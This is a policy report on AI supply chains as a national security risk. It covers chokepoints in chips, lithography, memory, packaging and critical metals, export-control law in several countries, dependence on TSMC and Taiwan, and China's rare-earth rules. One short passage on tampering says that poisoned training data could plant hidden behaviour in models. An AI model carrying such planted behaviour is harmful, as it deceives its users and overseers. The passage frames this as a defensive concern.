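# AI Supply Chains and Technology Leakage as National Security Risks

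## The AI supply chain and how national security analysts assess it

The AI supply chain is everything companies need to build and run AI systems: raw materials, chipmaking machines, chip designs, chips, data centres, software and the trained models themselves. Governments treat it as a national security issue because a few firms and countries supply most of its stages and the finished systems have military, intelligence and cyber uses. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. Since 2023 China has restricted exports of several metals that chipmakers use.

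Officials have not settled what the AI supply chain covers. The definition in *Supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council (Brackett, 2026), includes both physical and virtual resources. Brackett warns that officials cannot set priorities if the definition is too broad, and that they miss risks if it is too narrow.

### From raw materials to models

China dominates the refining of several materials at the start of the chain. It makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, a by-product of aluminium production used in radar, laser and power chips, according to Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey. The supply of rare earths for permanent magnets is nearly as concentrated. The International Energy Agency's release *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* puts China at around 60% of mining, above 90% of refining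 and almost 95% of magnet production. Japan is strong in materials that go directly into chip plants. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Shin-Etsu and SUMCO as major suppliers of silicon wafers, and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo as major suppliers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the circuit pattern.

Chipmaking machines come mostly from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, which print the finest circuit patterns and are essential to leading-edge plants. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market, or about a fifth, ahead of Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA.

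Engineers design chips with specialised software and reusable blocks of circuitry. American firms earned 68% of the value added in supplying these tools in 2022, and 65% in designing logic chips, which perform computation. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government publication, reproduces these figures from Boston Consulting Group. Nvidia, an American designer, dominates AI chips, also called accelerators. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints and industrial policy, puts its share at about 86%, although the figure draws on analysts' estimates and in part on a source from 2021. Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres.

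Nvidia owns no chip plants. Like Google, Amazon and AMD, it sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For advanced chips, that foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of advanced fabrication, and TSMC keeps more than 90% of its capacity in Taiwan. Across all foundry work, including older processes, TSMC had 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

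A logic chip is of little use for AI until a packaging plant joins it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of the HBM that Western designers use, and SK Hynix has about 57% of the market. TSMC does roughly 90% of the advanced packaging. Its CoWoS process places the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Memory is now the most expensive component. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory rose from about half of the component cost of leading AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

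Contract manufacturers then mount the chips on boards and build the boards into server racks. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron of Taiwan do much of this work, as do Dell and Super Micro of the United States. This is the hardest hardware stage to trace. A server has many parts, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes assembly spread across Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. The difficulty of tracing servers matters for enforcement because a smuggler can redirect a finished server far more easily than a lithography machine the size of a bus.

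The racks go into data centres, many of which belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most capable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, a University of Surrey paper (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A small number of firms in these two countries produce the models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China.

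Much of the software between the hardware and the models has no owner in the ordinary sense. Brackett points out that nearly every AI system, including commercial ones, depends on open-source libraries that outside volunteers and companies maintain. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. In 2025, downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, overtook those of American ones. Airbnb, Pinterest and Notion have built Chinese models into their products.

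### Reading the shares

AI chips have, in practice, one supplier, but broad statistics make chipmaking look fairly spread out because they combine AI chips with chips for products like washing machines. By value added, China led the world in wafer fabrication in 2022 with 24%, compared with 18% for Taiwan and 10% for the United States.

Trade data can mislead in the same way, because they record the last country to ship a metal, which may not be the country that extracted it. Between 2021 and 2024 the United States bought only 18% of its gallium metal from China and half from Canada and Japan combined. Yet producers outside China accounted for about 1% of the world's primary gallium output, and the United States extracted none.

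Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²) on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, and American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. *Artificial Intelligence* gives HBM a score of 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 (the square of TSMC's 90% share) and EUV lithography about 10,000. The index is a good first filter, but it does not account for how long a buyer would need to find another supplier or which government could order the supplier to stop.

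Concentration also differs from shortage. Packaging was the scarce input in late 2024 and early 2025. Packaging capacity then grew and memory ran short, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Logic chips were never as scarce, even though TSMC dominates their production, because the four largest American designers of AI chips needed only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025 and could outbid phone and laptop makers for more. A chokepoint is a stage controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others. They can use it to hurt one chosen buyer without disrupting the rest of the market, whereas a shortage raises the price for everyone.

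### How the chain can fail

The simplest way a supply chain can fail is for supply to stop. A government may order this, as China did with rare earths in April 2025, when some carmakers outside China had to halt production. War and accidents can also cut off supplies that chipmakers need, even when nobody is targeting the chip industry. When fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the disruption spread from oil to aluminium, sulphur and helium, according to the IEA. Chip plants use helium to cool wafers.

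Technology leakage is the unwanted transfer of strategic technology to a rival, whether by sale, smuggling, theft, hiring or copying. The kind of technology that leaks matters as much as the amount. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to the US Senate by a former White House official who wants tighter controls, distinguishes finished chips, which give China computing power now, from chipmaking machines, which would let it make its own chips later. By that reasoning, the machines warrant stricter controls than the chips. Leakage can also happen without any hardware changing hands, since a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre gets most of the benefit of owning them.

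The remaining kind of failure is tampering, where a component arrives on time from a lawful supplier but somebody has altered it. Software is the easiest target, since a single altered open-source package can reach thousands of systems within hours. Models are a newer target. An attacker who can plant material in the training data may be able to plant behaviour in the model. The defence against tampering is inspection, since stockpiles and export licences don't prevent it, but nobody yet has a dependable way to inspect a trained model for hidden behaviour.

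Measures meant to prevent one failure can cause another. An export ban that keeps a technology from a rival also cuts off supply to any ally it covers. Woodward and Rogoyski base their paper on such a case, in which an American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide and users in allied countries lost them without warning. Buying only from domestic firms lowers the risk of tampering but raises the risk of depending on too few plants.

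### What makes a chokepoint usable

The standard account is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They observe that global networks grow unevenly because newcomers connect where others already have, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Whoever has legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. American officials drew intelligence from its records after 2001, and in 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

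A supply chain differs from a payments network in that goods such as chips take months to make and buyers can store them, but the same logic applies if three conditions hold.

A chokepoint requires few suppliers and slow substitution. The shares above show that EUV machines, HBM, packaging and gallium have few suppliers, but not how quickly buyers could find alternatives. Gallium would be slow to replace even though its market is tiny, with American imports of the metal worth about $15 million in 2025. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016. According to the IEA, a refiner returning to the market would face capital costs 20% to over 150% higher than the dominant supplier's and operating costs around 50% higher. For very pure gallium, it would have only one or two specialised equipment makers to buy from. In many military uses, gallium chips have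 no effective substitute. The IEA therefore ranks materials by alternative supply routes and substitutes as well as by concentration.

Finally, a government must have power over the supplier, even if the supplier's factories are in another country. Samsung, a Korean company that makes memory in Korea, shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. A new round of American export controls then all but closed the Chinese market to it. The United States had this power because Samsung's factories use American machines and software. Restricting ASML's exports took more diplomacy because the Dutch government issues the licences. Washington has worked with the Dutch government since 2019 to keep EUV machines out of China.

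Using a chokepoint may destroy it, because a country that loses access has a strong reason to build its own supply. TechInsights reports that Chinese equipment makers gained business as foreign suppliers pulled back under the American restrictions. Feith counters that China came to dominate or build up solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls to provoke it, and that it is still far behind at the frontier. He cites an estimate that Huawei would make 62,000 to 160,000 top-end chip equivalents in 2026, against about 6.9 million for the United States. This gap is strong evidence that the controls have limited China's production so far. The comparison with solar panels is weaker, because it shows that China pursues self-reliance even without controls, but not whether controls speed it up. Brackett takes the middle view that controls have slowed China's AI ambitions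 without crippling them.

### The American legal tools

Most of the American measures rest on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under a 2018 statute. The regulations govern civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. They apply to American products anywhere in the world, to foreign products with more than a set share of controlled American content, and, under the foreign direct product rule, to certain goods made abroad with American technology or machines. The United States was able to restrict Korean memory chips under this last rule.

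Whether a seller needs an export licence depends on four things: the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. For AI chips, the item test uses technical thresholds such as processing speed. BIS sorts destinations into country groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The location of a company's headquarters can count as well as its address. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in third countries such as Malaysia. According to Feith, a gap in the rules had apparently let Chinese companies' subsidiaries buy these chips during the previous year.

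The Entity List names buyers that the government considers a risk, including companies, universities and individuals. Sellers need a licence to send them goods under the EAR, often with a presumption that BIS will refuse. The list's weakness is that it covers only the parties it names. In 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend the restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, then shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation. Feith complained in June 2026 that new listings were on course for their lowest number in a decade.

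BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular sale by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish it. Nvidia received one of these letters in August 2022 covering its A100 and H100 chips, weeks before the public rule. Sending a letter is faster than drafting a general rule, but it leaves competitors, allies and the public unsure what the policy is.

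A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. If an American laboratory shows such technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China, and the laboratory may need a licence. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. The concept dates from a time when the sensitive technology was a blueprint or a manufacturing recipe, and it is much harder to apply to a service with millions of users. When the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models covered foreign nationals inside the United States, the company could not quickly tell them apart from other users.

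These tools all control what Americans transfer to foreign parties. Separate procurement statutes let federal agencies exclude a supplier from their purchases if they judge it to be a supply-chain risk.

### How other governments frame the problem

The European Union's Economic Security Strategy of June 2023 lists supply-chain resilience and technology leakage as separate risks, alongside attacks on critical infrastructure and economic coercion. The separation is useful because supply-chain risks call for more suppliers, while leakage calls for screening and export controls. Member states remain responsible for export licensing, so the Dutch government, rather than the EU, decides whether ASML can export a machine.

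Japan prioritised securing its supply of critical products. Its Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the government designate these products, which include semiconductors, and subsidise their production or stockpiling. The act also lets the government screen equipment in essential infrastructure and keep sensitive patents secret. Japan licenses exports under an older foreign-exchange law, which it used in 2023 to add 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls.

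South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies own secrets that others want, rely more on criminal law. Under South Korea's industrial technology law, the government designates "national core technologies", and their owners must get approval or notify the government before transferring them abroad. Since July 2025, leaking one overseas has carried a fine of up to 6.5 billion won as well as prison. A separate Korean law, in force since 2024, deals with supply disruptions. Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to make economic espionage an offence, with five to twelve years in prison for passing core technologies to a hostile foreign power. Taiwan's list of protected technologies includes chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below.

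China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers goods, technology and services with military uses and allows the government to take reciprocal measures when another country abuses export controls against China. Regulations of December 2024 added detailed licensing rules for dual-use items. In October 2025 China announced restrictions on foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths or depend on Chinese processing technology. These closely resembled the foreign direct product rule that the United States uses against China. China suspended the restrictions for a year in November 2025.

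### Questions to ask of a case

Any single dispute over the chain mixes several of these elements, and the participants have reasons to blur them. A company that loses sales will talk about cost, and an official who has just signed an order will talk about the threat. It helps to ask first whether the risk was a stoppage, a leak or a tampered component, and then who held the chokepoint, if there was one, and which legal tool the government used. The measure's effect is usually the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and smuggling is concealed. The cost is easier to see, though it often falls on third parties such as allied customers.

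Cyber defence and the safety of the models have become pressing questions only recently. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski argue from such results that access to leading models is becoming part of a country's defences. They add that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, so the danger for a country without that access is mainly in the future.

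## Dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips

TSMC both fabricates and packages almost every leading AI chip. A second supplier for only one of these steps gives buyers little protection if TSMC stops work.

Chipmakers name each process generation, or node, after a length such as 5 or 3 nanometres. The names no longer match any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area and less power for the same work. AI chips mostly use the 5-nanometre family, which includes 4-nanometre, and the 3-nanometre family. In the second quarter of 2026, the 5-nanometre family brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue and the 3-nanometre family 30%, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 66% of all revenue. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026)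 reports, using TrendForce's data, that orders for AI servers kept both families' production lines full that quarter.

TSMC has rivals at the newest node. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. These were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and AI chips are harder to make because they are much larger. In a simple model where defects fall at random, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of phone chips measuring one square centimetre have no defects, compared with about 45% of AI chips measuring eight square centimetres. Designers can make some defective chips sellable by switching off the faulty parts, but a foundry still needs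 very low defect rates before it can compete to make AI chips.

Changing foundries is also slow. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that it takes about five years to learn a new foundry's process, run test chips, prepare capacity and reach high volume. Wei has an interest in saying so, but TSMC also says it needs five to seven years to bring its own next node, A14, from development to high volume.

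The packaging shortage eased in 2025 but has since worsened again. Wei said in July that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel that might relieve it. EMIB-T joins chips through small silicon bridges, while TSMC's CoWoS uses a full layer of wiring. TSMC is ahead on package size. It mass-produces packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. Wei believed that no other company could yet do this.

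High-bandwidth memory also depends partly on Taiwan. Each stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that connects the memory to the processor. TSMC makes some of these dies on its 3-nanometre lines, though Samsung can make them in its own foundry. A stoppage in Taiwan could therefore delay some memory as well as the processors it serves.

All the leading-edge foundries need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML. New plants in Arizona or Japan use the same machines, so they reduce dependence on Taiwan but not on ASML. Losing ASML would do damage more slowly than a halt at TSMC, which would cut off new chips within weeks, because plants can keep using the machines they have for as long as they can get parts and servicing.

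### Plants outside Taiwan

TSMC is building in the United States, Japan and Germany, but of these sites, only Arizona makes AI chips so far. The table draws on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), 张, Focus Taiwan and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

| Plant | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | Producing, and contributing to profits |
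| Arizona, second | 3 nm | Building complete; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2 nm or newer | Machines due to arrive from September 2027 |
| Arizona, fourth | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation began by July 2026 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first | Older processes, including image sensors | Producing since the end of 2024 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second | 3 nm | Volume production due in 2028 |
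| Dresden, Germany | Older processes, for cars and industry | Under construction; the start depends on demand |

Work on TSMC's fifth Arizona plant began in early December 2026, but reports differ on how much the company has pledged to invest. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Arizona Expansion, Pledges Another $100 Billion* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Wei announced a further $100 billion. The White House gives a total of $365 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). But The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reports that TSMC confirmed the total was still $265 billion, which it reached with a $100 billion pledge in July. The schedule matters more than the total, and in July Wei declined to give a firm schedule, saying it would depend on the market and customers.

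Packaging is the weak point in Arizona's chip production. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that the plant's first Nvidia GB300 processors, made in mid-2026, still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. In January TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona, according to Manufacturing Dive. It has since signed a ten-year agreement with the American packaging company Amkor to expand capacity in the state (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). When Amkor broke ground on its own Arizona factory in 2025, it said production would begin in early 2028. Until one of these plants opens, a blockade of Taiwan would leave most of Arizona's AI wafers without a packaging line.

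Most of the new capacity will also be in Taiwan. TSMC plans 13 leading-edge and packaging plants there over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. The company says it starts each new node in Taiwan because production engineers need to work closely with the research teams. Its 2-nanometre process entered high-volume production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in late 2025, almost two years before 3-nanometre production is due to start in Arizona.

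### What an interruption would cost

Two widely cited studies estimate that a blockade of Taiwan would cost trillions of dollars, although they measure different things. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated in December 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, assuming it stopped all of Taiwan's international trade. The largest item was up to $1.6 trillion a year in lost revenue at companies that could not get Taiwanese chips. Rhodium considered the total conservative because it left out sanctions, any military response and most knock-on effects.

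In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan that drew in the United States would cost the world about $10 trillion in the first year, or 10% of GDP. Its models combined the loss of chips with disrupted shipping, trade barriers and falling financial markets. Taiwan would lose 40% of its GDP, China almost 17% and the United States almost 7%. A blockade without a war would cost about 5% of world GDP. In both scenarios, the loss of chips did the most damage to the world economy.

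The chip losses are so large because a product usually cannot ship without all its parts, even the cheap ones. In 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that a shortage of mostly inexpensive chips cost carmakers $210 billion in revenue. The weakest assumptions in such models concern substitution and time. Companies can redesign products, reuse chips and ration them to their most profitable lines, and the losses from a short blockade could be partly recovered later. But both studies predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's quarterly revenue has more than doubled since Rhodium published its estimate, and much of the growth has come from data centres.

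Stocks of finished chips would not cover a long interruption in supply. TSMC held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but this includes unfinished wafers, and most of it is presumably in Taiwan, where a blockade would trap it. Customers don't appear to hold much either. Wei said that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips are being used, not stored.

A blockade could shut down the chip plants without damaging them, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, ran 26 war games of a blockade for a 2025 report. It found that without new deliveries, natural gas, Taiwan's largest source of electricity, would run out in about ten days and coal in about seven weeks. The government could reserve the remaining power for chip plants, but only by taking it from households and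 other industries.

Earthquakes have so far done much less harm. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million). A smaller earthquake in January 2025, closer to its Tainan plants, cost it NT$5.3 billion. Both losses were small for TSMC, but neither earthquake struck directly beneath its main cluster in Hsinchu.

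### Helium and gas during the war on Iran

The war on Iran that began in February 2026 tested part of this dependence. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium, as a by-product of natural gas, and supplies about a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas. Both leave the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz. Helium is hard to stockpile because liquid helium slowly boils away.

In April, TSMC told investors that it bought helium and hydrogen from several suppliers in different regions and held safety stocks. It said Taiwan's government had secured enough natural gas through at least May and was looking for more from other regions. TSMC expected no near-term disruption to its operations, but warned that some gases and chemicals would probably cost more.

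Results for the following months fit that forecast. In the second quarter TSMC's revenue rose 12% and its gross margin rose to 67.7%, helped by fuller use of its plants, so higher gas prices did no visible damage. The combined revenue of the ten largest foundries, most of them in Asia, rose 11.5% in the same quarter, which makes a general stoppage very unlikely. Revenue is an imperfect guide, since price rises can hide a fall in output, and foundry figures exclude the Korean memory makers. The war was also a less severe test than a blockade of Taiwan would be, because ships could still bring gas to the island from Australia and the United States.

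### A six-month halt, worked through

National totals of lost output do not measure how a halt in chip deliveries would affect AI. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A short calculation from this growth rate shows the effect of a six-month halt.

If sales keep doubling every nine months, so does the installed stock. Suppose the last nine months added 1 unit of computing power. The nine months before added ½, the nine before that ¼, and so on, for a total of 2. The next nine months will add another 2 and bring the stock to 4.

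Call the stock at the start of the halt S. Six months is two-thirds of a doubling period, so without a halt the stock would grow to:

S × 2^(6/9) ≈ 1.59 S

With no deliveries, and ignoring retirements, it stays at S. The shortfall is:

1 − (1 / 1.59) ≈ 0.37

The world would have about 37% less AI computing power than it otherwise would. The same calculation gives 60% less for a one-year halt.

If the factories restart at their old rate and then grow as before, the stock stays six months behind its former path, and the shortfall remains at 37%. If they restart at the rate they would have reached without the halt, the missing 0.59 S becomes a smaller share of the growing stock, and the shortfall drops to about 19% nine months later. The second case requires the plants to survive and their expansion to continue during the halt, which is plausible after a brief loss of power but not after a war.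 The example assumes that all AI chip production stops, although Samsung and Chinese foundries would still make some chips.

If TSMC halted production, the chips already in data centres would keep working. They need electricity, cooling, software and occasional spare parts, but no continuing supply from the foundry, whereas an oil embargo cuts off fuel that users burn and have to replace. Existing AI services could continue, but companies that had planned on new chips to train larger models or serve more users would have to ration the chips they had. The shortage would slowly worsen as chips failed, because operators would have few replacements.

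### Moving production abroad

The United States has used money and the threat of tariffs to bring chip production home. In 2024 the Biden administration awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants, and in 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for building chip plants from 25% to 35%. Under a January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan, Taiwanese companies building American chip plants may import up to 2.5 times the plants' planned capacity free of the chip tariffs during construction. In return, Taiwan promised $250 billion of investment by its companies and another $250 billion in credit guarantees.

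These measures are meant to protect against a loss of supply from Taiwan, and TSMC appears able to afford them. It expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin, which is above 65%, by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. It is less certain that the measures would provide enough protection, because Arizona will cover only part of American demand for years, and its AI chips will depend on Taiwan until they can be packaged elsewhere. Money spent on packaging outside Taiwan would therefore probably reduce the risk sooner than the same amount spent on another wafer plant.

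Many in Taiwan fear that the island will lose protection as chip plants move abroad. Journalist Craig Addison's 2001 book *Silicon Shield* popularized the argument that the chip industry protects Taiwan, and Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase "silicon shield" in 2021 as Taiwan's president. In this view, China hesitates to attack because its own industry needs Taiwanese chips, and the United States has a stronger reason to defend a supplier it cannot replace. Reducing its dependence would therefore give the United States less reason to intervene.

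The chips' protective effect is hard to establish because nobody can observe an attack that was deterred. The argument that China would hold back to preserve its chip supply has weakened, since American controls already deny it the best AI chips that TSMC makes. China would still lose the less advanced chips, and in Bloomberg's model it loses more than twice as large a share of its GDP as the United States. But leaders who regard Taiwan as a question of sovereignty may accept that loss. The argument that the United States would defend Taiwan for its chips is more plausible, though the United States was committed to Taiwan's security long before TSMC existed. China also could not expect to capture the industry intact, because the plants need foreign materials and servicing, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely.

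Taiwan has responded by letting companies move production abroad while keeping the newest processes at home. Officials said in late 2025 that under the "N-2 rule", companies could take abroad only technology at least two generations behind Taiwan's best. An earlier version required a gap of one generation. The government also reviews large investments, and in July 2026 it approved a $20 billion transfer from TSMC to its Arizona subsidiary (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*).

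How strict the N-2 rule is depends on how officials count generations. TSMC groups A16, its next process after 2-nanometre, with the 2-nanometre family. If officials count A16 separately, Arizona's 3-nanometre plant will be two generations behind in 2027. If they follow TSMC's grouping, the plant will be only one generation behind until A14 enters production in 2028. The same question will arise for the later Arizona plants, which TSMC intends for 2-nanometre and newer processes.

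The two governments also disagree about how far the move should go. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in January 2026 that the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible the following month, arguing that an industry built over decades could not simply relocate. TSMC's building plans are closer to Cheng's view, though the company is looking beyond Arizona. In October Wei confirmed that a team was assessing sites in Texas, and that TSMC was discussing using Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk is planning, on condition that TSMC would run it.

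## China's export controls on rare earths and chip materials

Chip plants in Taiwan, and the plants in Arizona and Japan meant to back them up, use metals that China refines. By October 2025, China had written export rules for these metals that applied even to goods made in other countries. It has since suspended the broadest rules, but in November 2026 European buyers were still paying about 125 times the Chinese price for yttrium oxide, which protects the inside of chipmaking machines.

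### Where the metals go

Gallium and germanium matter most in the parts of a data centre that move power and data. Engineers combine gallium with nitrogen to make chips that convert electricity with little loss, and with arsenic to make lasers that send data between racks. Germanium in the core of an optical fibre helps keep the light inside. Making the newest processors also requires tiny amounts of silicon-germanium in thin layers.

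Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Dysprosium and terbium help neodymium magnets stay strong when hot, and such magnets drive motors in chipmaking machines and hard disks. Several other rare earths go into sputtering targets, the metal plates from which a machine knocks atoms onto a wafer to form a thin film. Yttrium protects the machines that etch circuits with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also wears away the machines' parts. 王 (2026) explains in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* that particles from the worn parts can land on a wafer and ruin chips, so manufacturers coat the parts with yttrium oxide.

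Rare earths are hard to separate, though not especially rare in the ground. Neighbouring rare earths are so alike chemically that a solvent separates them only slightly in each pass, so a refinery repeats the step hundreds of times to reach the purity that chipmakers need. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Myanmar mines large amounts and sends the ore to China. A new mine outside China can even add to China's share of refining. South Africa's Steenkampskraal, for example, has lined up Chinese buyers for its first output, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

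### From licences to a ban

China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium in July 2023 and added antimony in 2024. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China issued Announcement 46. One clause banned exports of any dual-use item to American military users. Another barred, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, even for civilian use. The law firm GvW (2025) pointed out that both clauses also applied to European companies that might resell Chinese material to American customers.

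In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium, to any country. The rules caused a magnet shortage that spring, which led Ford to close a Chicago plant for a week.

Six more notices, issued on 9 October 2025, covered additional rare earths, refining equipment, battery technology and industrial diamonds. According to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*, only lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium would remain outside the controls.

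### How the October rules worked

The furthest-reaching of the six was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), issued by China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM). Under the notice, a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to ship certain foreign-made magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing magnets to a third country if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It could also need a licence, whatever the percentage, because of the refining or magnet-making technology used to make the product. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the notice as the ministry's first detailed account of how it would apply its export law abroad. The comparable American threshold is usually 25%, though it is zero for some chipmaking machines.

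Reports at the time applied the 0.1% test to whole chipmaking machines. For a machine priced at $200 million:

$200,000,000 × 0.001 = $200,000

The machine would fall under the rule if it contained Chinese rare earths worth more than $200,000. The legal basis for this example is weak, however, because the notice's list of controlled goods does not include chipmaking machines. The example relies on an appendix with a template for the declaration that suppliers must give their customers. The template extends the rule to any product that "can be used independently" and contains more than 0.1% of the listed material.

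The notice also did not specify which price to use. In November 2026, dysprosium oxide cost roughly $220 a kilogram in China and $4,875 in Europe. A $200 million machine would cross the threshold with about 900 kilograms of the oxide at the Chinese price, but only 41 kilograms at the European price. Yttrium oxide would not count, since the notice lists yttrium only as a metal.

The rule was far stricter for parts. A $50,000 motor would have needed a licence if it contained $50 worth of Chinese dysprosium, or about 220 grams at the Chinese price. A machine's spare parts could therefore have needed a licence even when the finished machine did not.

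MOFCOM would refuse licences in principle for foreign military users, and for companies at least half owned by buyers on its control lists. It would review applications case by case if the goods were for making or developing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers, which in practice means flash storage. The same review would apply to machines and materials for making such chips, and to research on AI with potential military uses. The notice did not define AI with potential military uses, a category that could include almost any leading model.

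Case-by-case review is milder than a ban, but applicants would have had to tell MOFCOM who their customers were and what they were making. This would have given China an overview of the foreign chip industry, much as SWIFT gave American officials a view of bank payments. China suspended the tests for foreign-made goods before they were due to start on 1 December 2025, so it never gained that overview from this rule, and nobody knows how it would have enforced the tests.

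### What happened in November 2026

The suspension resulted from a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025. According to Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls Certain Critical Minerals Related Items*, China paused the six notices until 10 November 2026 and the civilian ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. The White House said China would also issue general licences for American users and their suppliers. In return, the United States cut the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl trafficking, paused port fees on Chinese ships and suspended its own rule on companies half owned by listed parties. US controls on advanced chips were not part of the deal and stayed in force.

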